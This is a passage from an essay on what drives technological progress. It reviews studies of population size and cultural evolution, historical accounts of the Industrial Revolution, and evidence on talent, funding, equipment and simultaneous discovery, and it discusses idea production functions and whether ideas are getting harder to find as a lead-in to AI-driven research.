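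The second supporting study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, covers 40 groups of small-scale food producers. Population size explained 27% of the variation in the number of kinds of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of tool parts, while risk had no significant effect. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* mentions that population may matter more among food producers than among hunter-gatherers.

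Henrich and colleagues say that most of the negative studies measured the wrong population. A band of 200 hunters who regularly meet their neighbours may share the ideas of several thousand people, so the band's size is a poor measure of how many people contribute to its tools. This objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because unless researchers measure contact independently, anyone can attribute a failed prediction to unrecorded contact.

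Even a reliable correlation between population and technology would not show what causes it. Better fishing gear can feed more people, so technology may increase population as well as result from it. Larger societies also have more specialists, and someone who builds canoes all year will probably build better ones than someone who builds one every few years.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

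Population studies can't show what people were thinking when they improved a tool. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) studied this experimentally in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping rail as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. The wheel rolls faster when the weights are close to the axle, which makes it easier to turn, and when its centre of mass is high, which gives it a faster start.

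The participants worked in chains of five. Each person after the first saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. To test their understanding, the experimenters showed each participant ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. The wheels became faster from the first person in a chain to the last, but the participants' understanding did not improve.

In a second version, people could also pass on their theories of how the wheel worked, but this had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheels improved. Most of the theories concerned only one of the two factors, and people who inherited such a theory explored a narrower range of designs.

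The psychologist François Osiurak thinks the experiment understates the role of reasoning. He and his colleagues argue that human technology depends on technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects will act on one another. When they partly repeated the wheel experiment in 2021, they found that understanding did increase as the wheels improved. Derex has since moved some way towards a broader view, co-writing *Beyond social learning*, which argues that the emphasis on social learning has distracted researchers from other mechanisms of cultural evolution. *Not by transmission alone* likewise stresses that selection can act only on inventions that somebody's thinking has produced.

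The wheel is also an easy case for trial and error. Almost any arrangement of the weights produces a wheel that rolls, and the participants learn its speed within seconds. A random change to a kayak is more likely to sink it, and a random change to a food-processing method might take years to show its effects. So the experiment shows that people can improve some technologies without understanding them better, but it doesn't show how many technologies can be improved this way.

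### Population and growth over the very long run

The economist Michael Kremer applied the link between population and invention to the whole of human history. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer starts from the fact that everyone can use one person's idea. If every person is equally likely to have a useful idea, the growth rate of technology is

g = πN

where N is the number of people and π is how inventive each of them is. For most of history, food supply limited population, so better technology soon led to more people. More people then had more ideas. Population should therefore grow faster as it gets larger, and Kremer found that world population roughly followed this pattern until the second half of the twentieth century.

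Kremer also compared five regions separated by the rising seas that isolated Tasmania: the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The ranking fits the theory, but five regions is a very small sample, and they also differed in their crops, animals and much else. Estimates of ancient populations are also rough.

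Kremer and Henrich both link technology to population size, but they disagree about how strong the link is. In Kremer's equation, doubling the population doubles technology's growth rate. In Henrich's, it adds about 0.69β to the change in skill per generation, whether the population starts at a thousand or a million. Individual ability also matters in both equations. In Kremer's, doubling each person's inventiveness has the same immediate effect on growth as doubling the population.

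Large brains and shared knowledge did not quickly lead to rapid progress. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* describes the same feedback between population and technology and finds that it roughly fits the Holocene, the warm period of about the last 12,000 years. The preceding late Pleistocene remains a puzzle, because people with large brains had already lived for a very long time with little sustained innovation.

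*Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) suggests one reason why the ability to copy and improve tools need not lead to endless progress. In its simulation, a society gains resources when its technology suits its needs and goals, and it spends those resources on changing the technology as well as the needs and goals. Most simulated societies ran out of resources. Technology kept growing only when goals expanded and tools improved enough to meet them. The simulation is too abstract to date or explain any particular event.

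### Intelligence as a precondition and as something that varies

Supporters of the cultural explanation accept that it took intelligence to get started. Muthukrishna and Henrich include "smart ancestors" among the conditions that make cumulative culture more likely, because somebody has to discover things worth copying. Copying well also takes cognitive ability, such as working out what another person is trying to do. So Muthukrishna is comparing people who already have human minds when he says, in LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), that for innovators "it's better to be social rather than smart".

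Once human minds existed, population, contact and stored knowledge varied far more than inherited ability seems to have, so they are more likely to explain why technology changed so much in the last 20,000 years. Measured ability may have changed, however. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that culture helps explain the large rise in IQ scores over time. If they are right, some of the intelligence that people now bring to invention comes from earlier inventions, including writing and schools.

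None of this settles what would happen if minds became much better than human ones. Perhaps our ancestors crossed a threshold when they became able to accumulate knowledge, and that gain can't be repeated. Yudkowsky doubts this because the printing press brought great gains even though speech and writing already let people accumulate knowledge. He suggests that humans may be only 1% of the way past the threshold, and imagines thousands of copies of Einstein who could transfer complete skills to one another. He also acknowledges that the first 1% might have brought most of the benefit.

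In Henrich's equation, such perfect copying would make α zero, so no skill would be lost, even in a tiny population. It would also make β zero, because there would be no lucky mistakes to select, so skill would stay the same. Any further progress would have to come from deliberate invention or from new combinations of what the copies already knew.

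## What do talent, money and institutions each contribute to invention?

For most of history, technology advanced in spurts that slowed or stopped. In Britain after about 1760, the advance kept going, and it has since spread to much of the world. Nobody has shown that the British of 1760 were born cleverer than their grandparents or the French, so most historians look for the cause in the inventors' surroundings. They disagree about whether knowledge, prices or political institutions mattered most.

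### Why sustained progress began in Britain

The economic historian Mokyr (2003) argues in *Thinking About Technology and Institutions* that technology depends first on knowledge. He defines a technology as a set of instructions for making or doing something, based on known facts about nature. Some of these facts come from outside science. For example, once Europeans knew that a continent lay between them and Asia, they could write new instructions for navigators. People who know more about nature can write better instructions, provided that the knowledge reaches the farmers and technicians who could use it. Writing and printing make knowledge easier to find, and so do customs that bring scientists and craftsmen together.

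Mokyr argues in books on the period that this cost had become unusually low in eighteenth-century Britain. Scientific societies and public lectures spread useful facts, educated people had come to believe that the study of nature should improve daily life, and Britain had many mechanics skilled enough to turn a drawing into a working machine. He also notes that English and Scottish engineers travelled to the Continent in the early nineteenth century to teach what the British had learned, which suggests that the know-how was scarce there.

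The economists Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer found evidence in France that knowledge mattered. They counted how many people in each city had subscribed to the *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century reference work with many technical plates. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster once industry arrived, while ordinary literacy did not predict growth. The main objection is that this culture of knowledge flourished in Paris as well as in Birmingham, so it can't by itself explain why Britain industrialized first. The early cotton machines also didn't need much science. James Hargreaves, who built the spinning jenny, was a weaver, and Richard Arkwright, who made a fortune from a rival machine, had been a barber and wigmaker.

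Robert Allen, another economic historian, starts with prices in Britain, where wages were high by the standards of the time and coal was cheap. Suppose a machine costs £10 a year to own and run and does the work of one labourer. Where labourers earn £15 a year, the machine saves £5, and where they earn £8, it loses £2. Inventors will bother to develop it only where wages are high. Allen calculated that a spinning jenny earned its owner close to 40% a year in England, less than 3% in France and nothing in India. Steam engines fit the same pattern. The early ones burned so much coal that few people could afford to run them away from a coal mine. British engineers spent the next century reducing the engines' coal use, and eventually they were worth buying in countries where coal was expensive.

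The main objection is that British labour may not have been as expensive as Allen thought. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that hand spinners, mostly women and children, earned much less than he had assumed, so the jenny would have saved less money. British workers may also have earned more because they produced more, in which case their labour was not expensive for what it produced. And a large reward doesn't guarantee an invention. In 2003 Mokyr listed inventions that would have made somebody hugely wealthy but that nobody had achieved despite great effort, including controlled nuclear fusion and a laptop battery that lasts for a flight to Tokyo. Such batteries now exist, but nobody has yet produced fusion power commercially.

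Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) that political institutions matter most. Rulers with unchecked power can seize an inventor's profits, or block a technology that threatens them and their friends, so few people find it worthwhile to invent. England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 made the crown answer to Parliament. They argue that this made property safer and markets more open, so inventors could expect to keep some of what they earned.

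Their most striking evidence comes from Korea. The North and the South shared a language and a culture when the border divided them in 1945, but the South became many times richer under different institutions. However, South Korea grew rich at first largely by adopting foreign technology, so the comparison is better evidence about how technology spreads than about how it is invented. The evidence for England is weaker. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that returns on land and other capital hardly changed after 1688, although they should have fallen if property had suddenly become safer. The Dutch had fairly open institutions about a century before the English and became rich without starting an industrial revolution.

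Mokyr argues that institutions also steer talent. Every country has a limited number of ingenious people, and rewards influence whether they become engineers, priests, generals or mafia chiefs. A country could therefore invent more by changing those rewards, without anyone becoming more intelligent. No single set of rules seems to be necessary, though, since Switzerland, Japan and the United States all produce advanced technology under quite different ones.

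All three explanations could be right. Perhaps knowledge made the machines possible, prices made them worth building, and institutions let the inventors profit. But the Industrial Revolution happened only once, so economists can't observe how it would have gone with more expensive coal or a stronger monarchy. They have instead tried to measure how much each input contributes by studying later events that changed one and left the others mostly unchanged.

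### When universities lose scientists or buildings

German universities lost scientists and buildings for reasons unrelated to how promising a department's research was. The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically suspect scientists in 1933, and Allied bombs destroyed university buildings during the Second World War. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared departments that suffered different losses. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies), while losing 10% of its facilities reduced it by 0.05. The departments recovered from the bombing but not from the dismissals.

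These figures make people look about four times as important as buildings, but they don't isolate the effect of intelligence. A scientist who leaves also takes away years of training and a reputation that attracts others. Waldinger found that dismissing stars did by far the most damage because stars are crucial for recruiting other successful scientists. The loss to the world was smaller than the loss to Germany, since many dismissed scientists continued their work abroad.

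Buildings may also be a poor stand-in for research equipment, because a university can replace them. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied about a hundred fires, floods and other accidents at research institutions in Europe and North America, excluding any that hurt people. They matched 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. After an accident, laboratory heads published 16% fewer papers on average, with no sign of recovery twenty years later. The fall was about twice as large for the best 5% of papers as for the weaker half.

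Scientists who lost equipment that anyone can buy recovered within about two years, which agrees with Waldinger's result. Those who lost instruments or materials they had made themselves usually did not. In 2002, for example, a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. A cleverer biologist might have planned the work better, but would still have had to wait for the organisms to breed.

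Some scientists did recover from the loss of self-made equipment. They tended to have older laboratories and to change the direction of their research afterwards, perhaps because the old equipment had kept them on a topic with little left to discover. Older laboratories also tend to have more senior, better-connected heads, so the laboratory's age may not explain the recovery. Baruffaldi and Gaessler did not study the loss of people, so they can't say whether equipment matters more than scientists. But their results show that Waldinger's evidence from bombed buildings understates the importance of tools.

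### Émigré chemists and Soviet mathematicians

Some of the scientists whom Germany dismissed went to the United States, so researchers can study the arrival of talent as well as its loss. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) followed all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, 26 of whom later worked in the United States. Moser and her co-authors then examined American patents in 166 fields where German chemists had been active, comparing the 60 fields in which the émigrés had patented with the other 106.

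After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% more in the émigrés' fields than in others. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues also used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when nobody could have been choosing a topic for its prospects in America. This gave a larger rise of 71%. They suggest that the first figure is too low because antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. The estimates fall most when the calculation allows each field its own trend before 1933, so part of the rise may already have been under way.

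The émigrés brought about this increase largely by attracting newcomers, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields. The émigrés themselves took out only 157 American patents over half a century, about as many as American inventors took out in one average field in one year, and the Americans already working in those fields did not become more productive. The Americans who invented alongside émigrés became more active, as did those Americans' own collaborators. Germany had led the world in chemistry, so the émigrés brought knowledge that was scarce in America as well as unusual ability, and the study can't separate the effects of the two.

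An influx of talent can also reduce the output of people already in the field. Moser and colleagues mention work by George Borjas and Kirk Doran on the Soviet mathematicians who came to the United States after the Soviet collapse. American mathematicians in the same fields then published less, possibly because the number of journal pages and university posts could not grow quickly. The chemists, by contrast, had come to a country whose large chemical industry could employ more inventors.

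### Ability and opportunity

Émigré professors had already succeeded, but to find out how much ability matters from the start, researchers need to measure it before anyone knows who will succeed. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) does this using the International Mathematical Olympiad, where teenagers from around the world try to solve the same six problems for up to 42 points. It traces the careers of all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000.

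Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations, and points on the hardest problems best predicted later work. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as somebody with a doctorate from a top-ten mathematics department. But only about nine participants won a Fields Medal, so that ratio depends on very few people. A high score may also reflect practice as well as natural ability, and Agarwal and Gaule do not try to separate the two.

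Country of origin mattered too. Participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. Judging by the effect of each extra point, coming from a poor country had about the same effect as scoring 13 points lower out of 42. Agarwal and Gaule looked for the missing medallists in other academic subjects and in visible jobs in industry, but did not find more of them. Some may have had good careers that left no trace online, or may have entered the contest mainly to get into university. If participants from all countries had published at the rich-country rate, the whole group would have produced about 10% more papers.

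This calculation covers only teenagers who reached an Olympiad. Rich countries have about 15% of the world's population but won 64% of the gold medals, so probably many people who could have won never entered.

Opportunity also varies within rich countries. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked patent records to tax returns for 1.2 million American inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income. The paper then used the school test scores of 2.5 million New York City children to test whether ability explained the gap. Mathematics scores at about age eight predicted who would invent, but accounted for less than a third of the gap. Scores at thirteen accounted for about half. Either poorer children fall behind during those years, or tests at thirteen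 better measure the ability to invent.

To get around the weaknesses of tests, Bell and colleagues looked at what people invent. Boston inventors who grew up in Silicon Valley tend to patent in computing, while those who grew up in Minneapolis, where many firms make medical devices, tend to patent in that field. A child whose parents patented amplifiers is much more likely to patent amplifiers than antennas. Girls are more likely to enter a field if women near their childhood home were inventing in it, but the number of local male inventors makes no difference to them. Genes are unlikely to explain such specific patterns, so contact with inventors during childhood probably has a real effect. Bell and colleagues estimate that moving a child from an area like New Orleans to a more inventive one like Austin would raise the child's chance of becoming an inventor by 17% to 50%.

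The women and poorer people who become inventors produce patents about as influential as everyone else's. If barriers kept out only people with mediocre ideas, those who got through should be better than average, so this suggests that America is also missing some potential stars. Bell and colleagues calculate that the number of inventors would quadruple if women, minorities and people from poorer families invented as often as white men from rich families. But that many inventors would also need more laboratories, employers and funding. Without them, some of the newcomers would be in the same position as the Soviet mathematicians.

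Finland has a better measure of ability because most young men there take an intelligence test when they start military service. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) matched the test results of about 350,000 men to their patents and their parents' education and income. Even in Finland, with its free universities and fairly equal incomes, men with the richest fathers were about ten times as likely to invent as men with the poorest. Most of this difference disappeared after adjusting for the parents' education and occupation and the man's own IQ. Being in the top 5% for IQ, compared with being slightly below average, then raised the chance of inventing by 3.5 percentage points. Having a father with a doctorate raised it by 2.8 points, and having a father in the top 5% of incomes by only 0.7. IQ also predicted which of two brothers close in age would invent,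 so IQ is not just a proxy for family background.

*The social origins of inventors* (Marginal Revolution, 2017) quotes a paper that attributes 66% of the explained variation in who invents to IQ and 16% to parental education. These are shares only of the variation that the model captures, and the model leaves much about who invents unexplained. About 19% of the inventors were in the top 5% for IQ, but given the sample size, only about one in twenty men in that top 5% had ever patented anything. Agarwal and Gaule describe the same correlation between IQ and invention as "relatively weak".

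The Finnish and American results need not conflict, because they answer different questions. Bell and colleagues asked why rich children become inventors more often than poor ones, and ability at the age of eight explained little of that. The Finnish team asked what distinguishes men who invent from men who do not, and IQ was the best predictor they had. Similarly, height could be the best predictor of who plays professional basketball without explaining why one city produces more players than another.

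Schools can change how much family background matters. *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) is a later study of 1.45 million Finns. It estimates the effect of parents' education by using how far they lived from a university at age 19, because those who lived closer were more likely to get a master's degree. Having a parent with a master's degree greatly raised a child's chance of becoming an inventor. This effect became much weaker after Finland replaced separate school tracks with comprehensive schools in the 1970s. The reform let more children with talent become inventors, whatever their parents' education.

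### What research money buys

An inventor with ability and a good education still has to pay for the work. Mokyr cites a calculation that about 80% of the benefits of new technology go to people other than the inventor. Private investors therefore tend to spend less on research than would be best for society, although curiosity and the hope of honours make up for some of the shortfall. Governments try to close the gap with grants, but their effect is hard to measure because the most promising projects are also the most likely to get them.

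Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, got around this by using the funding rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. NIH committees score applications against others in the same branch of science, but separate institutes, each covering certain diseases, provide the money. Whether an institute can fund an application depends partly on how well its other applicants happened to score. Some areas of research therefore get more money than others for reasons that have little to do with their promise.

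Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.3 more patents by private companies, or roughly $4.3 million per patent. In *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?*, the legal scholar Ouellette (2018) points out that there was no measurable sign that public money replaced research companies would have paid for anyway. The estimate relies mainly on the scientific papers that patents cite. Ouellette notes that companies often use knowledge without citing it and cite papers that had no real influence on them, so the true return could be higher or lower. Patent counts also don't measure value, since a single patent may protect a major drug or something that nobody ever sells.

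Money contributes to invention only by paying for other inputs, such as staff, instruments and laboratory animals. The result still bears fairly directly on whether intelligence is the bottleneck, because the applications near the funding line already had capable scientists and a plan but lacked money.

### Simultaneous invention

Able and well-funded people still have to start from what others already know. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas argued in 1922 that this sets the timing of most inventions. They listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). The light bulb also had many early inventors. Such coincidences should be rare if genius determines the timing, but they are likely if an invention becomes possible only when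 its parts exist, since several people may then notice at about the same time. Nobody could build a steamboat before there were steam engines, and once there were, at least half a dozen people tried.

World War I provides separate evidence that existing knowledge matters. It cut scientists off from their colleagues on the other side, and a boycott of German and Austrian scientists continued after the war. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, compares scientists who had depended on the latest foreign research with those who had depended on research from their own country. Those who lost access to the foreign work produced less basic science, and less of it was used in new technology, though they were presumably no less intelligent than before.

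One objection to Ogburn and Thomas is that the people on their list were hardly average. The sociologist Robert Merton, who compiled his own list of 264 simultaneous discoveries, accepted that most discoveries would have happened without the person who became famous for them, but he thought this was compatible with genius. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 simultaneous discoveries, and about 30 other scientists, many of them famous, made the same discoveries between them. On Merton's view, a genius can do the work of many other scientists, so without Kelvin physics would have reached the same results, but probably later.

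Merton's list allows a rough estimate of how much more ability would help. Suppose that each discovery that has become possible is made by *m* people on average, working independently, and that the actual number varies by chance. The share of discoveries that exactly *k* people make is then

P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

so the number made by three people, divided by the number made by two, should be m/3. Merton counted 179 discoveries with two discoverers and 51 with three, which gives an *m* of about 0.85. The formula then implies that nobody makes about 43% of the possible discoveries in the period when they first become possible. Doubling the number of equally capable scientists would double *m* and reduce the missed share to 18%. Scientists would then make 82% of the possible discoveries instead of 57%, an increase of just over 40%. Even unlimited talent could add only about three-quarters,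 because by then nobody would be missing anything.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made a similar calculation and compared it to people picking apples without looking at what the others are doing. The calculation treats all discoveries as equally difficult, which they clearly aren't. Some may be too difficult for any human, but a much more intelligent mind might make them. The calculation also leaves out that one discovery makes others possible, so faster discovery makes further discoveries possible sooner. And historians probably overlook many duplicates, which would make the estimate of *m* unreliable.

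A discovery does not always come as soon as it is possible. Gregor Mendel worked out the basic rules of heredity from pea plants and published them in 1866, but almost nobody noticed. In 1900, three botanists reported similar results within a few months of one another. That timing fits Ogburn and Thomas's argument well, but Mendel had got there 34 years earlier with little more than a garden, patience and some arithmetic. Existing knowledge and tools determine how early a discovery can happen. The number of able people working on the problem, and whether anyone listens to them, affect how long it takes after that.

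### Why these effects may not hold beyond the human range

Talent has a large effect in nearly all of these studies, but how large depends on the other inputs. Aghion and colleagues found that a high IQ raised the chance of inventing by more when the father's income was high. Mokyr makes a similar point about countries. Engineers move from countries like Zimbabwe to countries like Germany, because they are more productive near people and firms like the ones they trained with. If poor countries lacked only trained people, engineers would be able to earn the most there and would move the other way. A simple model of this multiplies ability by opportunity, so a tenth more ability gives ten extra papers to somebody who would have written a hundred, and one extra to somebody who would have written ten.

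If this is right, the effect of one able person is a poor guide to the effect of raising everyone's ability. The 26 émigré chemists joined an economy of millions of people and could draw on its existing laboratories, students and companies, but those laboratories could not have served 26 million chemists.

Some of the measured effects also come from competition. The Fields Medal goes to at most four people every four years, so if all mathematicians became twice as able, the number of medals would stay the same. The same may be partly true of patents. If companies have a fixed number of research jobs and give them to the cleverest applicants, IQ will predict who becomes an inventor even if it adds little to the number of inventions. Competition affects publications and citations less, though journal space and readers' time are also limited.

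The Finnish data give some support to people who expect a great deal from higher intelligence, because the effect of IQ gets stronger towards the top. If scores follow a bell curve, the middle of the top 5% is at an IQ of about 129, and the middle of the next 5% is at about 122. Each extra point raised the chance of inventing by about 0.09 percentage points between a slightly below-average score of 94 and a score of 122, and by about 0.15 percentage points between 122 and 129.

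But extending this curve to machines would require a scale that goes beyond people, and IQ only measures how a person compares with others of the same generation. A score of 129 means doing better than about 97% of them, but a score of 300 has no clear meaning because there is nobody to compare it with. The curve also describes men with human lifespans and working hours, and with roughly the same Finnish laboratories and companies around them. A mind that could solve problems beyond any human might find much more to invent than the curve suggests, or it might have plenty of ideas but too few experiments to learn from.

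## Why does more research effort not bring proportionally more progress?

More talent and money can increase invention in a single field or university department. But whole countries have expanded their research enormously, and their technology has not improved proportionally faster. Economists study this with an idea production function, an equation that relates new technology to research inputs and existing knowledge.

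### The idea production function

The most common version goes back to work that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of technology = S^λ · A^(−β)

S is research effort, such as the number of researchers. A is the level of technology, which could be total factor productivity or the performance of a single product. (The full equation also has a constant that sets the units.)

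The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of technology's growth rate with respect to research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast, at least at first. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. In the rough calculation from Merton's list of simultaneous discoveries, twice as many scientists made just over 40% more discoveries, which implies a λ of about 0.5.

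The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder it becomes to improve technology by another 1% as technology advances. If β is 0, it gets no harder, and doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles technology's growth rate, as in Kremer's equation for population. If β is 3, the same number of researchers improve technology only an eighth as fast once it is twice as good. If β is negative, each advance makes the next one easier, and progress keeps speeding up even when effort stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues note that β is clearly positive in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, though AI that does its own research could add a feedback loop that those industries lacked.

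Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3. The number of researchers grows by 3% a year and technology by 1% a year. A government then permanently doubles the number of researchers, which continues to grow by 3% a year from its new level.

1. Technology immediately starts growing by 2% a year instead of 1%.
2. As technology rises above its old path, further improvement becomes harder and growth slows. Technology is 14% above the old path after 23 years and 21% above it after 50.
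3. The lead approaches 26%. At that point, progress is twice as hard as it would have been (1.26³ is about 2), which cancels out the doubled effort, and growth is back at 1%.

So doubling research effort eventually makes technology 26% better than it would have been. Making it twice as good would take eight times as many researchers, and making it ten times as good would take a thousand times as many.

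In this model, the long-run growth rate of technology is the growth rate of research effort multiplied by λ/β, so it falls to zero if effort stops growing. This is a problem if researchers have to be human. In *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, Kenny (2023) warns that the world is producing fewer potential innovators as population growth slows.

### How much more effort the same progress takes

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measure how much harder progress has become. They define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the "effective number of researchers". For the whole economy, they calculate this number by dividing research spending by the average wage of men with at least a bachelor's degree. Their measure of effort therefore includes money for laboratories and computers, converted into the number of graduates it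 could have employed.

Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. An article in the magazine Asterisk summarises this result and others:

| | Progress | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Density grew steadily by about 35% a year | Rose 18-fold |
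| Major US crops, 1969–2009 | Yields grew steadily by about 1.5% a year | Rose 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop |
| Whole US economy since the 1930s | Productivity growth slowed | Rose about 20-fold |

Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress by new drugs and by the years of life saved from diseases such as cancer. Research productivity also fell by these measures, but less steadily, and for cancer it rose for some years first. In the economy as a whole, research productivity fell by about 5% a year. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline.

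The table allows a rough estimate of β. When technology grows at a constant rate, the growth in effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty. In that case, if λ is 1, β is the growth rate of effort divided by that of technology. This gives a β of about 0.2 for chips and between 3 and 5 for crops.

With a β of 0.2, permanently doubling research effort would eventually make chips more than thirty times as dense as they would otherwise have been. This multiple is far larger than the one for crops, but the two gains are similar when measured in years. Chip research effort was already doubling about every ten years, so doubling it overnight would eventually put chips about ten years ahead of schedule. Doubling crop research effort would eventually put yields 9 to 15 years ahead.

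Whether chip research has become less productive also depends on how output is measured. Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth. But chip density doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, growing about three-million-fold, so the number of transistors that each researcher added to a chip per year rose more than 100,000-fold. The measure matters less for crops. Yields did not double in 40 years, so each researcher added both less grain per acre and a smaller percentage increase.

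### Used-up ideas and longer training

Progress may take more and more research effort because people find the easiest ideas first. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion, traces this view to the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who remarked that people can discover the system of the world only once. The view is hard to test because nobody can count the ideas that remain. Economists usually infer from the decline in research productivity that easy ideas have run out, so any other explanation for part of the decline weakens the inference.

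Another possibility is that people take longer to become ready to look for new ideas, even if the ideas themselves are no harder to find. Newcomers have to learn what earlier inventors discovered before they can add to it. Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, called this the "burden of knowledge" in 2009. He found that inventors had become older when they got their first patent, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams. Kenny compares the stirrup, which required some knowledge of horses, leather and ironwork, with the Covid-19 vaccine, which required doctoral-level knowledge of RNA and much else. No single person knows everything needed to make such a vaccine, so people also have to spend time coordinating.

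Time lost to longer training can't explain much of the decline by itself. If training took up 15 years of a 40-year career instead of 5, researchers would lose less than 30% of their productive years, whereas research productivity in chips fell by about 94%. Most of the burden would have to come from specialists who can't see how their fields connect, or from the difficulty of running large teams. Researchers who do their best work when young would lose more than this calculation implies.

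### Less able researchers

The share of Americans who work in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people were already researchers, most of the newcomers would be less able and average ability would fall. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate the size of this effect from earnings. Researchers who moved to other graduate jobs earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people who only slightly prefer research to other work are less able at it than the average researcher. Earnings also became more unequal as more people went to college, as expected if the newcomers were less able.

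Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Another version of their paper, which Smith quotes in Noahpinion, gives a range of 37% to 53%. Ekerdt and Wu attribute the fall mainly to the growth of college education. The share of graduates who become researchers went down, which slightly offset the fall in average ability.

These estimates rely on a model of how people choose careers, and earnings are an imperfect measure of ability. But Ekerdt and Wu also found more direct evidence. Scientists and engineers in an American survey that began in 1997 scored lower on a military aptitude test than those in one that began in 1979, while other workers' scores did not fall. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations per year of patenting than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year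 of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the burden of knowledge could partly explain the drop in citations. They also cite Danish research in which the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when Denmark expanded its doctoral programmes.

A fall in researchers' average ability lowers the estimate of β. Suppose the number of researchers rises fourfold while their average ability halves. Effective effort then doubles once instead of twice. For the same improvement in technology, β is therefore half as large as it seemed, and any given growth in effort will bring twice as much long-run growth. Using actual figures, Ekerdt and Wu find that correcting for ability makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. In one standard model, this adds half a percentage point a year to income growth.

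Lower ability among researchers would leave most of the fall in research productivity unexplained. Halving their ability would halve research productivity, but if productivity fell 5% a year from 1960 to 2017, it would end at about one-seventeenth of its starting level.

### More ideas but less growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from changes in productivity or yields, so they can't tell a shortage of ideas from a failure to use them. Asterisk gives the example of better seeds that farmers don't buy because they haven't heard of them or because a new seed is risky. Yields would stagnate even if plant breeders were doing excellent work.

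*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) links 45 years of patents to records of all US firms, and examines the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth. The number of patents for a given amount of research rose. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. But average growth after adjusting for patents declined. Fort and colleagues conclude that firms' efforts to innovate contribute as much to growth as they did four decades ago, and that something else has weakened.

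According to Asterisk, the 2025 version of the paper reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending rose by 50% after 1977, though the figures vary too much to be sure that it rose. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar tripled, counting a patent as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. However, the stock market value of the average patent fell. The article suggests that markets have become worse at rewarding good ideas, and cites a study by Ryan Decker and colleagues that found that less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones.

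Patents are a weak measure of ideas, though, since a field's patent count hardly predicts how fast the field improves. Companies may also have learned to divide one invention among more patents, or to patent things they would once have kept secret. Counting only breakthroughs helps, but if breakthroughs are identified by their resemblance to later patents, fashionable new vocabulary could produce the same resemblance.

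Weaker markets also can't easily explain the results for chips. Transistor density measures what the best manufacturers can make, so it doesn't depend on how quickly customers adopt new chips or whether good firms gain market share. Weaker markets better explain the results for productivity across the whole economy, which depends on how widely new technology spreads as well as how good the best of it is. Ideas may have become harder to find in some fields while firms also became slower to use them.

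### If able researchers became unlimited

These explanations lead to different predictions about a world in which AI supplies as many able researchers as anyone wants.

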